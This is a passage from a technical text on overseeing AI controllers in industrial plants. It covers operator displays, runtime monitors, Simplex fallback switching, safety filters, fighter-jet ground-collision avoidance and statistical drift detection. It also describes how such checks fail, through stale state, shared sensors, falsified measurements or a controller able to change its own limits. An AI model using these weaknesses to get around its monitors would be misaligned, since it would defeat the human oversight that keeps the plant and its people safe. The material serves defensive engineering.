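A balance display needs more sensors than a simple level bar does, and their errors add up. If each flow meter can be wrong by 0.3 cubic metres a minute, an apparent imbalance of 0.6 may be only measurement error. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, added increasing amounts of noise to a simulated heating and water process. People with the ecological display reached their targets faster at every noise level. This suggests the display can help with control despite noise, but spotting a small leak in noisy data is a different task.

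### Modes and authority

A label naming the AI controller's mode helps only if the operator remembers what that mode permits. A better display would draw the permitted band on the tank's level bar, so that 38% looks normal in energy-saving mode but wrong when the AI is supposed to hold the level near 50%. Displays should also mark experimental moves, like those of Google's cooling controller.

The mode label must also come from the controller. If an operator selects "hold at 50%" and the network loses the request, a screen that repeats the operator's selection will show the wrong mode. A safer design shows the request and the controller's confirmation separately, along with when the mode last changed and whether a person or the software changed it.

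Some designers hide automation on purpose. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish automation that people can see into from automation that works so smoothly they don't notice it. Their example of the second is MCAS, the software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. According to Skraaning and colleagues, emails between the developers and the regulator show that the developers deliberately hid it from the pilots. Pilots don't have to pay attention to a hidden function while it works, but they have nothing to check when it fails.

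### Drawing the controller's plan

A model-predictive controller calculates its moves in advance, so a display can plot the planned valve positions and predicted levels, along with the limits, to the right of the current time.

Commercial products don't always show a controller's planned moves. In a thread on an Emerson control systems user forum, *is it possible to display the control horizon in MPC operate Pro*, an engineer wanted to see those moves before turning the controller on. The reply was that one product plots them and the other doesn't. O'Connor and Gopaluni note that, despite more than 20,000 articles on predictive control, research has paid little attention to better displays for the part of the controller that sets its economic targets.

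The controller makes a new plan at each step, replacing the one plotted on the screen. If the display kept the previous few plans visible as fainter lines, the operator could see whether the controller is holding a steady course or keeps changing it.

Many learned policies don't produce a plan that a display could plot. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) describes a policy as a direct mapping from the current state to an action. Given a level of 46%, the tank's policy might return "valve to 70%" and nothing else. Training has taught it to favour actions that lead to good results later, but it doesn't calculate what its later actions will be.

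To draw a trajectory, engineers have to connect the policy to a simulator of the process and run the two in turn:

$$\hat a_k = \pi(\hat x_k), \qquad \hat x_{k+1} = f(\hat x_k, \hat a_k, \hat d_k)$$

Here $\hat x_k$ is the predicted state of the tank at step *k*, $\hat a_k$ is the policy's action, $\hat d_k$ is the expected demand and *f* is the simulator. For example, the simulator might predict that opening the valve to 70% will bring the level to 49% in five minutes. The program gives that level to the policy, gets the action "valve to 60%" from it, and passes this action to the simulator. Repeating the five-minute step twelve times produces an hour's forecast.

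The resulting line shows what the policy would do if the simulator and the demand forecast were right. Errors accumulate with each round, and a simulator that assumes a clean heat exchanger will produce an overly optimistic forecast when the real one is fouled. If engineers use the simulator that trained the policy, the forecast will repeat any mistakes the policy learned from it. The screen should label the line as a simulation and show the forecast from an hour ago alongside what actually happened.

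Some learned controllers are easier to display. A screen for Google's cooling controller could have plotted the predictions behind each command. Driving models often output a planned path, which a screen can show.

Brandner and Lucia propose using a neural network to fill in the numbers in an ordinary operating recipe: start the pump at a certain rate, wait until the level reaches a certain value, stop, wait, then open the outlet by a certain percentage. As with a network that only tunes a PI loop, people can still follow the part that moves the equipment. An operator can read the current step and the condition that will end it, although the network may choose the numbers for later steps only when it reaches them. In a simulated polymerisation reactor, the method performed nearly as well as an optimal controller.

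### Whether showing the automation's reasoning helps

Researchers use the term transparency for how much of an automated system's workings operators can see. The evidence that more transparency improves supervision varies a good deal with what the display shows and what else operators have to do, though designers often assume that it helps.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. In two of them, crews performed better when the screens showed the activity of interlocks, controllers and other local automatic devices. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own dedicated display, and the benefit did not appear. A controller that adjusts one valve resembles the devices in the first two experiments, but one that coordinates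 a whole cooling plant is closer to the automation in the third, so assuming that a display of its activity will help would be risky.

Giving operators more information can also do harm. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, November 2025), published by the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, describes an experiment in which 24 Army aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing fuel. Automation took over a task when a model estimated that the workload was too high. Displays that showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions raised the aviators' workload and worsened their understanding of the situation. The aviators also understood the situation better when they could accept or refuse each handover than when the automation took over without their consent.

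The warning lights timed out after five seconds, so every glance at the extra panel left the aviators less time to deal with them. An operator on the slow tank can spare a minute to read an explanation and might well benefit from it. During an alarm flood, the same operator would be about as short of time as the aviators were.

Vogl and colleagues suggest showing the extra information only in certain phases or on demand. But Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automated advice no more accurately when they could choose how much information to see than when the setting was fixed. Greater transparency did improve accuracy in their experiments, which conflicts with the aviators' results. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

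*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and performance, so a display that helps operators answer awareness questions may not help them much in handling a fault. It makes sense for a company to keep authority, limits and actuator positions permanently in view, and to add the AI's reasoning only after a trial in which its own operators have to catch planted errors during their normal work.

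### Displays that direct the operator's gaze

Senders's students had to decide for themselves which dial to look at next. A display could help by highlighting what the operator most needs to see, but if it highlights too much, the operator will start to ignore the highlighting.

Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, used reinforcement learning to decide when a highlight is worthwhile. Their simulated user supervises four delivery drones, each with eight readings such as battery level and rotor state. The program tracks the true value of each of the 32 readings and the value the user last saw. At each step the learning system receives the reward

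$$R = -\sum_i w_i\,|x_i - b_i| - H n$$

where $x_i$ is the true value of reading *i*, $b_i$ is what the user believes it to be, $w_i$ is its importance, *n* is the number of highlights on the screen and *H* is the penalty for each one.

A rotor's state is 1 when it works and 0 when it doesn't, with a weight of 100. If a rotor fails and the user doesn't know, the system loses 100 points per step. Highlighting the rotor for one step subtracts 500 points (*H*), so it is worthwhile only if it shortens the time the user is unaware of the failure by more than five steps. If the user is likely to look there soon anyway, the system does better not to highlight the rotor.

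So far, the researchers have trained and tested this approach only with a simulated user, whose gaze came from a model they had earlier tuned on recordings of real people. In preliminary results, the system often highlighted critical events and removed the highlight once the simulated user had looked, but it sometimes failed to highlight an event when doing so would probably have helped. The researchers report no detection rates or response times, and tests with real users are still to come.

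Those tests matter because the simulated user learns a reading's value by looking at it. Real operators can look at a reading without taking it in, as Bainbridge noted of people who log readings. A display that counts every viewed reading as understood may remove the highlight from one that the operator still needs to act on.

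## Automatic checks that act before an operator can

The fast tank overflows before an operator can finish responding, even when a display directs them to the right reading. People have to set limits for such a process beforehand, and a program then checks each command against them. The program can do this in milliseconds and needs no information about how the AI controller chose the command.

### Limits and independence

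The simplest check is a clamp, which replaces any command outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. A rate limit restricts how fast a command can change. Suppose engineers let the tank's inlet valve open between 10% and 70% and move at most 5 points a minute. The valve is at 40%, and the AI controller commands 100%. The clamp reduces the command to 70%, and the rate limit lets the valve reach 45% after one minute and 70% after six.

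The rate limit slows good corrections as well as bad ones. Closing the valve from 70% to 10% would take 12 minutes, which is too long if the tank is about to overflow. Engineers can let the valve close quickly and open slowly, provided that closing it is always the safe direction.

Neither limit depends on the tank level. An opening of 70% may be fine when the tank is 40% full and dangerous when it is 88% full. An interlock does respond to the level, but only once the level reaches its trip point, and then it may shut down a whole unit.

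These limits offer very little protection if the AI controller can change them. CISA and its partner agencies warn that manipulated data, models or software could let an AI system bypass safety measures. The controller should therefore have permission to write only its own setpoints or valve positions. The interlock and the shutdown system should run on separate equipment that doesn't accept commands from the controller.

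Shutdown systems also need their own sensors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI controller overfills the tank once a year and the shutdown system fails to respond to one overfill in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, the tank overflows about once a century. Now suppose both systems use the same level sensor, and once in ten years it sticks at a low reading. The AI keeps filling the tank, and the shutdown system does not act. With the shared sensor, the tank overflows about once every nine years, nearly always because the sensor sticks, so a more reliable shutdown computer would hardly help.

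A check can also fail because it uses an old copy of the plant's state. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that decides to restart a conveyor. The decision takes about a second, and the command may then wait for confirmation. In the meantime, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart was acceptable when the model chose it but no longer is.

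In their experiments, any check on a copy of the state missed pauses that arrived between a few milliseconds and more than 100 milliseconds after the command was submitted. Only a check inside the controller that held the original state, run in the same scan that carried out the command, caught these pauses. The team used prototype software controllers, but the same reasoning should apply to most plants, so the last check belongs in the control system rather than on the AI's own server.

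### Turning a written rule into a monitor

Many safety rules involve time as well as a limit. For example, a plant might require the pressure in a vessel to stay below 10 bar at all times and, whenever it exceeds 8 bar, to return to 8 bar or less within three minutes. A runtime monitor, a program that checks a running system against a stated rule, needs the rule to be written unambiguously.

Signal temporal logic is a notation for such rules. It writes "always" as *G* and "eventually" as *F*, with the time allowed as a subscript. If *p* is the pressure in bar, the rule becomes

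$$G\,(p < 10)\ \wedge\ G\,\big(p > 8 \rightarrow F_{[0,3]}\,(p \le 8)\big)$$

The monitor can also calculate the rule's robustness, the margin by which the pressure satisfies or breaks it. For "below 10 bar", the margin at any moment is 10 − *p*. A rule with "always" uses the smallest margin over the period, and one with "eventually" uses the largest (*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, 2026). The signal satisfies the rule if the result is positive and breaks it if the result is negative, while zero is inconclusive.

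Suppose the pressure rises, falls back to 7.7 bar after six minutes and stays there.

| Minute | Pressure (bar) | Margin below 10 bar | Best margin below 8 bar, from now to 3 minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 1.4 | **−0.3** |
| 3 | 9.1 | **0.9** | 0.3 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

The first half of the rule holds with 0.9 bar to spare, and an ordinary alarm at 10 bar would not have gone off. The second half fails by 0.3 bar, because the pressure exceeded 8 bar at minute 2 and was still 8.3 bar when the three minutes ran out. Both halves have to hold, so the robustness of the whole rule is the smaller number, −0.3.

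The monitor could not have reached this verdict at minute 4, because the pressure still had a minute to recover. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) shows how to calculate robustness for such incomplete records. *RTAMT* (2025) describes a software library that calculates robustness while a system runs, so engineers don't have to program this from scratch.

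Robustness is easy to misread when a rule combines different quantities. A margin of 0.3 bar isn't comparable to one of 5°C, but the calculation returns the smaller number unless engineers scale them first. A positive margin also doesn't mean that the process will stay within its limits.

Some monitors therefore estimate the risk of a future violation. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an aircraft approaching a runway with vehicles on it, which it detects only through imperfect cameras. The monitor estimates the probability that the aircraft will come too close to a vehicle within a set number of steps. Its model gives each probability as a range, and the monitor uses the values in those ranges that make the risk highest. If the risk could be from 2% to 6%, for instance, it would report 6%. This makes the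 monitor less likely to miss a danger but more likely to raise a false alarm.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex design pairs the AI controller with a fallback controller and a small monitoring program that switches between them. Before each cycle, the program tests whether the fallback could still keep the process safe after one more cycle under the AI. If it couldn't, the fallback takes over immediately.

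Take a tank whose interlock trips at 95%. The level can rise by at most 2 points a minute, the fallback needs three minutes to stop the filling, and the program checks the level every minute. In the worst case, the level rises by 2 points before the next check and by another 6 while the inlet closes. If *L* is the present level and *r* the fastest possible rise, the AI may stay in charge as long as

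$$L + r\,(t_{\text{cycle}} + t_{\text{stop}}) < 95$$

The threshold for switching to the fallback therefore has to be no higher than 95 − 2 × (1 + 3) = 87%. If the level is 86.9% at one check, the AI keeps control, and the level can reach at most 88.9% by the next. The fallback then takes over and stops the rise by 94.9%, just below the trip.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same calculation in two parts. The designer first identifies the recoverable states, which are the levels from which the fallback can always succeed, here anything below 89%. The designer then subtracts a margin for how far the process can move in one cycle.

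| Change to the example | Switch needed by |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| The program checks every 10 seconds | 88.7% |
| The fallback stops the filling in one minute | 91% |
| The level can rise by 4 points a minute | 79% |
| The level sensor may read 1 point too low | 86% |

A faster valve gains much more here than faster checking.

A state can be within its limits and still be unrecoverable. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but it can't brake in time. The tank at 94% with the inlet wide open is in much the same position. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), treating a state within limits as recoverable is a common error in applied work, and the fallback needs more authority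 over the process than the AI has. If the AI can fill the tank faster than the fallback can stop the flow or drain the tank, the fallback may not be able to undo what the AI did.

This design suits learned controllers because the argument for safety depends only on the fallback and the switching test, so engineers can retrain the AI without repeating that argument. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for vehicles and robots that use large AI models, with a Simplex layer at the bottom. The models would help with perception and planning but not directly control the machine.

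Proving in advance that the fallback is safe can be difficult for a complicated process. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made while the system runs, so the fallback can itself be a predictive controller or a neural network. In one case study, neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands still kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding. However, the checks need a good model of how the process will respond, and predictions become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

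The designer also has to decide when the AI gets control back. In the traditional design, the fallback stays in charge forever, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). If the AI instead returns as soon as the level drops below 87%, it may open the valve again, lose control a minute later and keep repeating the cycle. As with a chattering alarm, the remedy is a gap between the two thresholds. The fallback might keep control until the level falls to 75%, or until an operator has found out what went wrong. Phan and colleagues add a rule for switching back, and retrain the AI on the situations in which it lost control.

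### Changing an action as little as possible

A safety filter passes the AI's safe commands unchanged and alters an unsafe one just enough to make it safe. When a command is only slightly too large, this is a less drastic response than replacing the AI completely.

The designer first chooses a function *h* that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. If the level must stay below 85%, then *h* = 85 − *L*. Hobbs and colleagues state the basic requirement: at the edge, where *h* is zero, *h* must not be falling. A filter that waited until then would have to act abruptly, so most filters use a stricter condition, known as a barrier condition, that tightens gradually:

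$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma\,h$$

The number *γ* sets how quickly the process may approach the edge. The process can move fast when it is far from the edge and *h* is large, but it has to slow down as it gets close.

Suppose the AI sets the tank's inflow, the outflow is steady at 1 point a minute, and *γ* is 0.2 per minute. The level rises at the inflow minus the outflow, so the condition becomes

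$$\text{inflow} \le 1 + 0.2\,(85 - L)$$

If the AI keeps asking for an inflow of 4 points a minute, the filter does the following.

| Level | Highest inflow allowed | Inflow sent to the valve |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 4 (unchanged) |
| 70% | 4 | 4 (unchanged) |
| 75% | 3 | 3 |
| 80% | 2 | 2 |
| 85% | 1 | 1 (the level stops rising) |

The filter does nothing until the level passes 70%, then trims the request more and more. A Simplex switch would have left the AI's command unchanged for longer, then taken control away completely. The example assumes the valve responds instantly. With a slow valve, *h* must account for the rise in level while the valve closes.

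When the AI controls several valves, the filter usually solves

$$\min_u\ \lVert u - u_{\text{AI}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition}$$

which picks the safe combination nearest to the requested one. If the AI asks two inlets for 3 and 2 points a minute and the total may not exceed 3, the filter sends 2 and 1. That is the smallest change mathematically, but it may not be the one an operator would choose. If one inlet carries a valuable product and the other carries water, cutting only the water would make more sense, and engineers would have to build that preference into the formula.

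Researchers differ on which design gives smoother control. Hobbs and colleagues say that switching can cause chatter, which wears out equipment, and that filters avoid it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) say in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that filters introduce chatter and must solve an optimisation problem while the system runs. Either outcome is possible, depending on the process and how carefully engineers tune the filter.

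Jäger and colleagues see a different weakness in Simplex. The set of states from which designers can prove that the fallback works is often small, so Simplex takes control from the AI earlier than necessary. Their method recalculates the set for current conditions and chooses among several fallback controllers. In tests on a mobile robot, the method kept the robot safe after they injected faults.

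### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used an automatic check of this kind since 2014, though it monitors human pilots rather than an AI. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to fly into the ground. Hobbs, who works for the Air Force, and colleagues describe how it works.

The system applies the Simplex test with a single, simple fallback, a recovery maneuver. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began that maneuver now. It relies on GPS and a digital terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin. When the predicted path, with a safety buffer, touches the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It hands control back once the aircraft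 is clear.

In May 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out in a hard turn at more than 400 knots. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Warnings sounded and the instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times, but the student could not respond. Auto GCAS pulled the F-16 out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a component it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

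In a 1995 study, the designers also measured what pilots would accept by having them fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

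Air Combat Command reports that tests of the automatic ground collision avoidance system up to 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, and that more than 600 F-16s had the system by 2016. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The Air Force extended the system to the F-35 in 2019. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version.

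This is good evidence that an automatic check can work where alarms and people fail. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes is less certain, because AFRL developed the system and a count of saves doesn't show how many crashes it failed to prevent. Ground collisions are also unusually well suited to an automatic check, because the ground doesn't move, engineers have mapped it, and pulling up is nearly always right. A chemical plant may have no equivalent safe action, since stopping the feed to a reactor can be as dangerous as continuing it.

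### Monitors that limit false alarms

Pilots came to trust Auto GCAS because it rarely intervened unnecessarily. This is harder to achieve with learned controllers, because engineers may have to derive the safety function from data too, and that function can be wrong or go out of date.

Cao, Wu and colleagues built a monitor for this problem in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026). A barrier certificate gives each state a danger score, which is at least 1 outside the safe region. If the score never rises on average from one step to the next, the chance of ever leaving the safe region is at most the starting score. For example, a process that starts with a score of 0.04 has at most a 4% chance of leaving.

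The monitor tests this condition by betting against it. It starts with 1 unit of evidence, *M*, and updates it at every step:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(B_{t+1} - B_t)\big)$$

Here *λ* is the stake, which the monitor chooses before it receives the next reading. If the certificate is right, the bets don't win on average, and the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A monitor that raises an alarm at 20 can therefore check at every step and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate doesn't keep to that limit when repeated, because each extra check is another opportunity for a false alarm.

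Suppose the score starts at 0.04 and rises by a fifth at every step. With the largest stake the method allows, the evidence also grows by a fifth each time and passes 20 after 17 steps. By then the score is 0.89, so the alarm comes just before the process leaves the safe region.

With a 5% limit and a valid certificate, the highest false-alarm rate the team observed from any starting point was 0.9%. They also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm with injected faults, such as commands rotated by 90 degrees, and stopped the arm at each alarm. This cut the number of runs in which the arm left its workspace from 83 to 19 out of 180. The monitor took 0.43 milliseconds per step, fast enough for a controller with a 50-millisecond cycle.

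The robot result used an "impatient" setting that raises alarms more readily. It started from a 10% limit on false alarms, but the formula for this setting allows them in up to about 27% of runs. No false alarms occurred in the runs without faults. At the standard setting, 40 of the 180 faulty runs were still unsafe.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers. In some runs, the arm left its workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. The guarantee also restarts with each run, which suits a robot task better than a plant that operates for months. If a plant treated every eight-hour shift as a run, a 5% limit would permit up to 55 false alarms a year.

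### When the monitor's readings are wrong

Most arguments for switching assume that the monitor knows the state of the process. Al-Eryani proves a condition under which switching still works when an attacker can falsify some of the measurements. If the attacker controls *q* measurements, the monitor must be able to tell whether the process is safe after losing any 2*q* of them.

Suppose the tank has two level sensors, one reading 50% and the other 92%. If either could be false, the readings alone don't show which one is. With a third sensor, the two correct readings agree, and the false one can be rejected. The plant therefore needs three sensors to tolerate one bad one, even if that sensor is merely broken.

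A monitor with too few sensors can keep the process safe by assuming the worst reading that could be true. It would switch to the fallback at 92%. But anyone who can falsify one sensor can then force a switch at any time.

Al-Eryani tested several monitors on a simulated mobile phone network. One treated the attacker's data as true and never switched, and the load reached about 53 times the safe limit. Another assumed the worst case and switched at step 13, before the load exceeded 58% of the limit. With three measurements from trusted sensors, which the attacker could not influence, the monitor could tolerate six false measurements instead of two. The proof assumes noise-free measurements, so the guarantee would be weaker with real sensors.

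### Laboratory rules compiled into guards

All these checks depend on somebody writing the right rule in a form a computer can use, but many companies have their rules in manuals and procedures written for people.

In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate laboratory safety rules into runtime monitors called guards. A rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach becomes a record that lists the two substances, the actions it covers (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to check and the response. When a robot is about to pour one substance into a container that holds the other, the guard blocks the action.

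In simulation, unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of cases with the full system and in 39.5% with guards from the same language model before its special training. A separate test of 70 unsafe scenarios shows where the remaining failures came from.

| Source of the guards | Unsafe scenarios caught, out of 70 |
|---|---|
| No guards | 7 |
| Simple text matching | 34 |
| LabGuard | 41 |
| Rules labelled by people | 54 |

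With better translation, the system could have caught as many as 13 more scenarios. No version caught the last 16 because the system lacked the types of rules they required, including one to track reactions that give off heat. In normal tasks, the guards intervened in no more than 0.5% of steps.

A guard that misses more than 40% of unsafe scenarios is not good enough as the main protection in a laboratory, and the team has not tested it on real equipment. It could still help draft rules for engineers to review, much as machine learning can propose alarm groups. The same kind of guard can also check a language model's proposals before they reach a plant.

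### Missing rules, poor models and needless switching

LabGuard's 16 scenarios are examples of the most basic failure, a missing rule. Similarly, a filter that only keeps the tank below 85% would not stop the AI controller from sending too little flow to the unit downstream. If the filter closes the inlet to protect the tank, it can also raise the pressure in the pipe that feeds it.

A correct rule can also fail because the process model behind it is wrong. The filter in the earlier example assumes an outflow of 1 point a minute. If the outflow falls to 0.5 and the filter still uses 1, the level settles at 87.5%, which is 2.5 points over the limit, even though every command satisfied the formula. If a worn valve takes five minutes to stop the filling instead of three, the switch at 87% comes too late and would have to come by 83%. Engineers can find such errors by regularly timing the valve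 and comparing the result with the number in the program.

Designers can allow for this uncertainty with bigger margins, but these cause needless switching. Each needless switch reduces production and disturbs the process, and staff who see enough of them may turn the check off, as the F-16 pilot predicted. In an extreme case, D'Agati and colleagues found that a check could reject every valid command because it refused commands whenever anything in the plant's data had changed, and unrelated values changed all the time. Checking only the conditions each command relied on solved the problem.

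A filter can also hide a bad controller, just as a control loop can hide a fouled heat exchanger. If the AI proposes too much inflow every few minutes and the filter reduces it each time, the level looks normal, and only the log of proposed and applied actions shows the corrections. A rising number of corrections may mean the controller has got worse, the process has changed or the limit is too strict. Engineers can find this trend with the statistical methods used to detect drift.

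### What the operator inherits after a switch

A successful switch leaves the operator with a process close to a limit, running under a controller they rarely use, just after something has gone wrong. Bainbridge's warning about taking over from automation also applies here, although the fallback gives the operator more time.

That time is limited, so even a fallback that is safe for the tank can require the operator to decide quickly. Suppose the fallback has closed the tank's inlet and stopped its level from rising at 93%, while the rest of the plant still draws off 1 percentage point a minute. If the pumps downstream need a level of at least 20%, the operator has 73 minutes to restart the flow. The unit that feeds the tank may have much less time, because its product has nowhere to go.

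To make that decision, the operator needs to know which rule caused the switch, what the fallback is doing, how long it can continue, and what has to be true before the AI can resume control. A message that reads only "AI control suspended" doesn't help much. If a suspect sensor caused the switch, the message should include another sensor to check. CISA and its partner agencies advise companies to include AI failures, and ways to bypass or replace the AI, in their existing safety procedures. Crews should also practise the switch so that they don't first experience the fallback during an emergency.

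## Detecting drift and abnormal behaviour with statistics

A safety filter or interlock catches only the faults that somebody wrote a rule for. Engineers can also record how a plant behaves when it is running well and have a program raise an alert when new readings don't fit that pattern. Such a detector can catch faults that nobody thought of, but it also reacts to harmless changes because they are new.

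### Normal readings in an abnormal combination

The simplest detector gives each measurement its own limits, often three standard deviations above and below the average, where the standard deviation measures how widely readings normally scatter. If readings follow a bell curve, a healthy measurement falls outside those limits 0.27% of the time. *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter, discusses how false signals arise when many measurements each have their own chart. With 50 unrelated, healthy measurements, at least one will fall outside its limits in about 13% of checks.

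Separate limits also miss faults that change how measurements relate to each other. In the heat exchanger from the earlier example, more liquid needs more steam, so the liquid flow and the steam valve opening normally rise and fall together. Suppose the flow averages 100 litres a minute with a standard deviation of 10, the valve averages 50% open with a standard deviation of 5 points, and their correlation is 0.9. A flow of 85 litres a minute and a valve opening of 57.5% are each ordinary, but the combination is strange. The valve is open wider than usual while less liquid is passing through, as would happen with fouling.

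The standard remedy is principal component analysis (PCA), which MacGregor and Kourti described for process plants in a 1995 review. Engineers take data from normal running, subtract each measurement's average and divide by its standard deviation. PCA then finds a few weighted combinations of the measurements, called components, that account for most of the variation. If **z** is a new set of scaled readings, the columns of *P* hold the weights, and $\lambda_k$ is the normal variance of component *k*, the detector calculates

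$$t = P^{\mathsf T} z, \qquad T^2 = \sum_k \frac{t_k^2}{\lambda_k}, \qquad \text{SPE} = \lVert z - P\,t \rVert^2$$

Hotelling's *T*² measures how far the plant is from its average in the directions in which it normally varies. The squared prediction error (SPE, also called *Q*) measures the part of the readings that the components cannot reproduce. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* treats a high *Q* as a sign of a new event that breaks the usual correlations.

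For the heat exchanger, one component with equal weights on flow and valve is enough. It has a variance of 1.9, which leaves 0.1 for the SPE. If healthy readings are to exceed each limit 1% of the time, the limits are 6.63 for *T*² and 0.66 for the SPE.

| Flow (l/min) | Valve | *T*² | SPE | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 57.5% | 2.4 | 0 | Ordinary busy period |
| 128 | 64% | **8.3** | 0 | Unusually heavy load, but the valve matches it |
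| 85 | 57.5% | 0 | **4.5** | Valve too far open for the load |

The calculation for a real plant is the same but with more columns. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a detector for a simulated reactor and distillation column. It reads 34 measurements and the outputs of eight controllers, and reduces these 42 signals to 23 components that cover 95.6% of the normal variation. The textbook formula gave a *T*² limit of 42.1, but 1% of the normal training readings were above 67.9, so they set the limit at 67.9. A company that relied on the formula would get more false alarms than it expected.

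### Slow drift

A limit on single readings is slow to reveal a small, lasting change. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become hard to dismiss:

$$S_t = \max\,(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest value, *μ* is the normal average and *k* is an allowance for ordinary scatter. The detector raises an alert when *S* reaches a threshold.

Suppose a safety filter normally trims the AI controller's commands 20 times a day, with a standard deviation of 5. After retraining, the average rises to 25. With *k* = 2.5, the cumulative sum grows by about 2.5 a day and reaches a threshold of 25 after roughly ten days. A daily limit of 35, three standard deviations above normal, would take 44 days on average to catch the same change.

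### Watching the AI controller as well as the process

Engineers can also apply the methods above to the controller, starting with its inputs, because a learned policy can behave unpredictably in conditions that were absent from its training data. The range check described earlier tests one input at a time, so it misses new combinations. For example, a cooling controller's training data may include many hot days with a full building and many cold days with an empty one, but no hot days with an empty building. On a hot public holiday, the temperature and occupancy would each be within range, but the combination would be new. Engineers can detect this by fitting *T*² and SPE to the controller's training data instead of the plant's recent history. However, whether an input is familiar doesn't determine whether the controller's action is right.

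Engineers can also run a conventional controller in parallel with the AI controller. It calculates commands from the same measurements but can't carry them out. As with Google's cooling controller, comparing the two sets of commands doesn't show which controller is right. An AI controller bought to act differently from a conventional one will always disagree with it to some extent, so a change in the size of the disagreement is more informative than the disagreement itself.

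The parallel controller's recommendation can drift if it has an integral term. Suppose the AI holds the tank at 52% while the parallel PI controller has a setpoint of 50% and the gains used earlier ($K_i$ = 0.5 per minute). The error of −2 points lowers the integral term by 1 point a minute. Because the PI controller isn't connected to the valve, it can't correct the error, and after an hour the integral term alone has lowered its recommended opening by 60 points, which makes the comparison meaningless. Engineers can avoid this by regularly resetting the integral so that the PI controller's output matches the valve's actual position, and comparing the two only for a few minutes after each reset.

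Some AI controllers contain several models, so a third check is to compare their predictions. If ten networks' predictions of a water temperature normally fall within 0.1°C of one another and suddenly differ by 0.8°C, the controller is probably in unfamiliar conditions. But networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong, so it also helps to compare each prediction with what happened. Google's controller predicted 15 minutes ahead, so this comparison would reveal a bad model only after those 15 minutes had passed.

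### Comparing control with the best achievable

A level may vary a lot because the controller is poor or because the process is hard to control. The Harris index distinguishes these causes by comparing the actual variation with the least that any feedback controller could achieve. Some variation is unavoidable because, after a disturbance, a correction doesn't affect the reading until the process has had time to respond.

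If the delay lasts *b* readings, the minimum variance and the index are

$$\sigma^2_{\min} = (1 + \psi_1^2 + \dots + \psi_{b-1}^2)\,\sigma_a^2, \qquad \eta = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2_{\min}}{\sigma^2_y}$$

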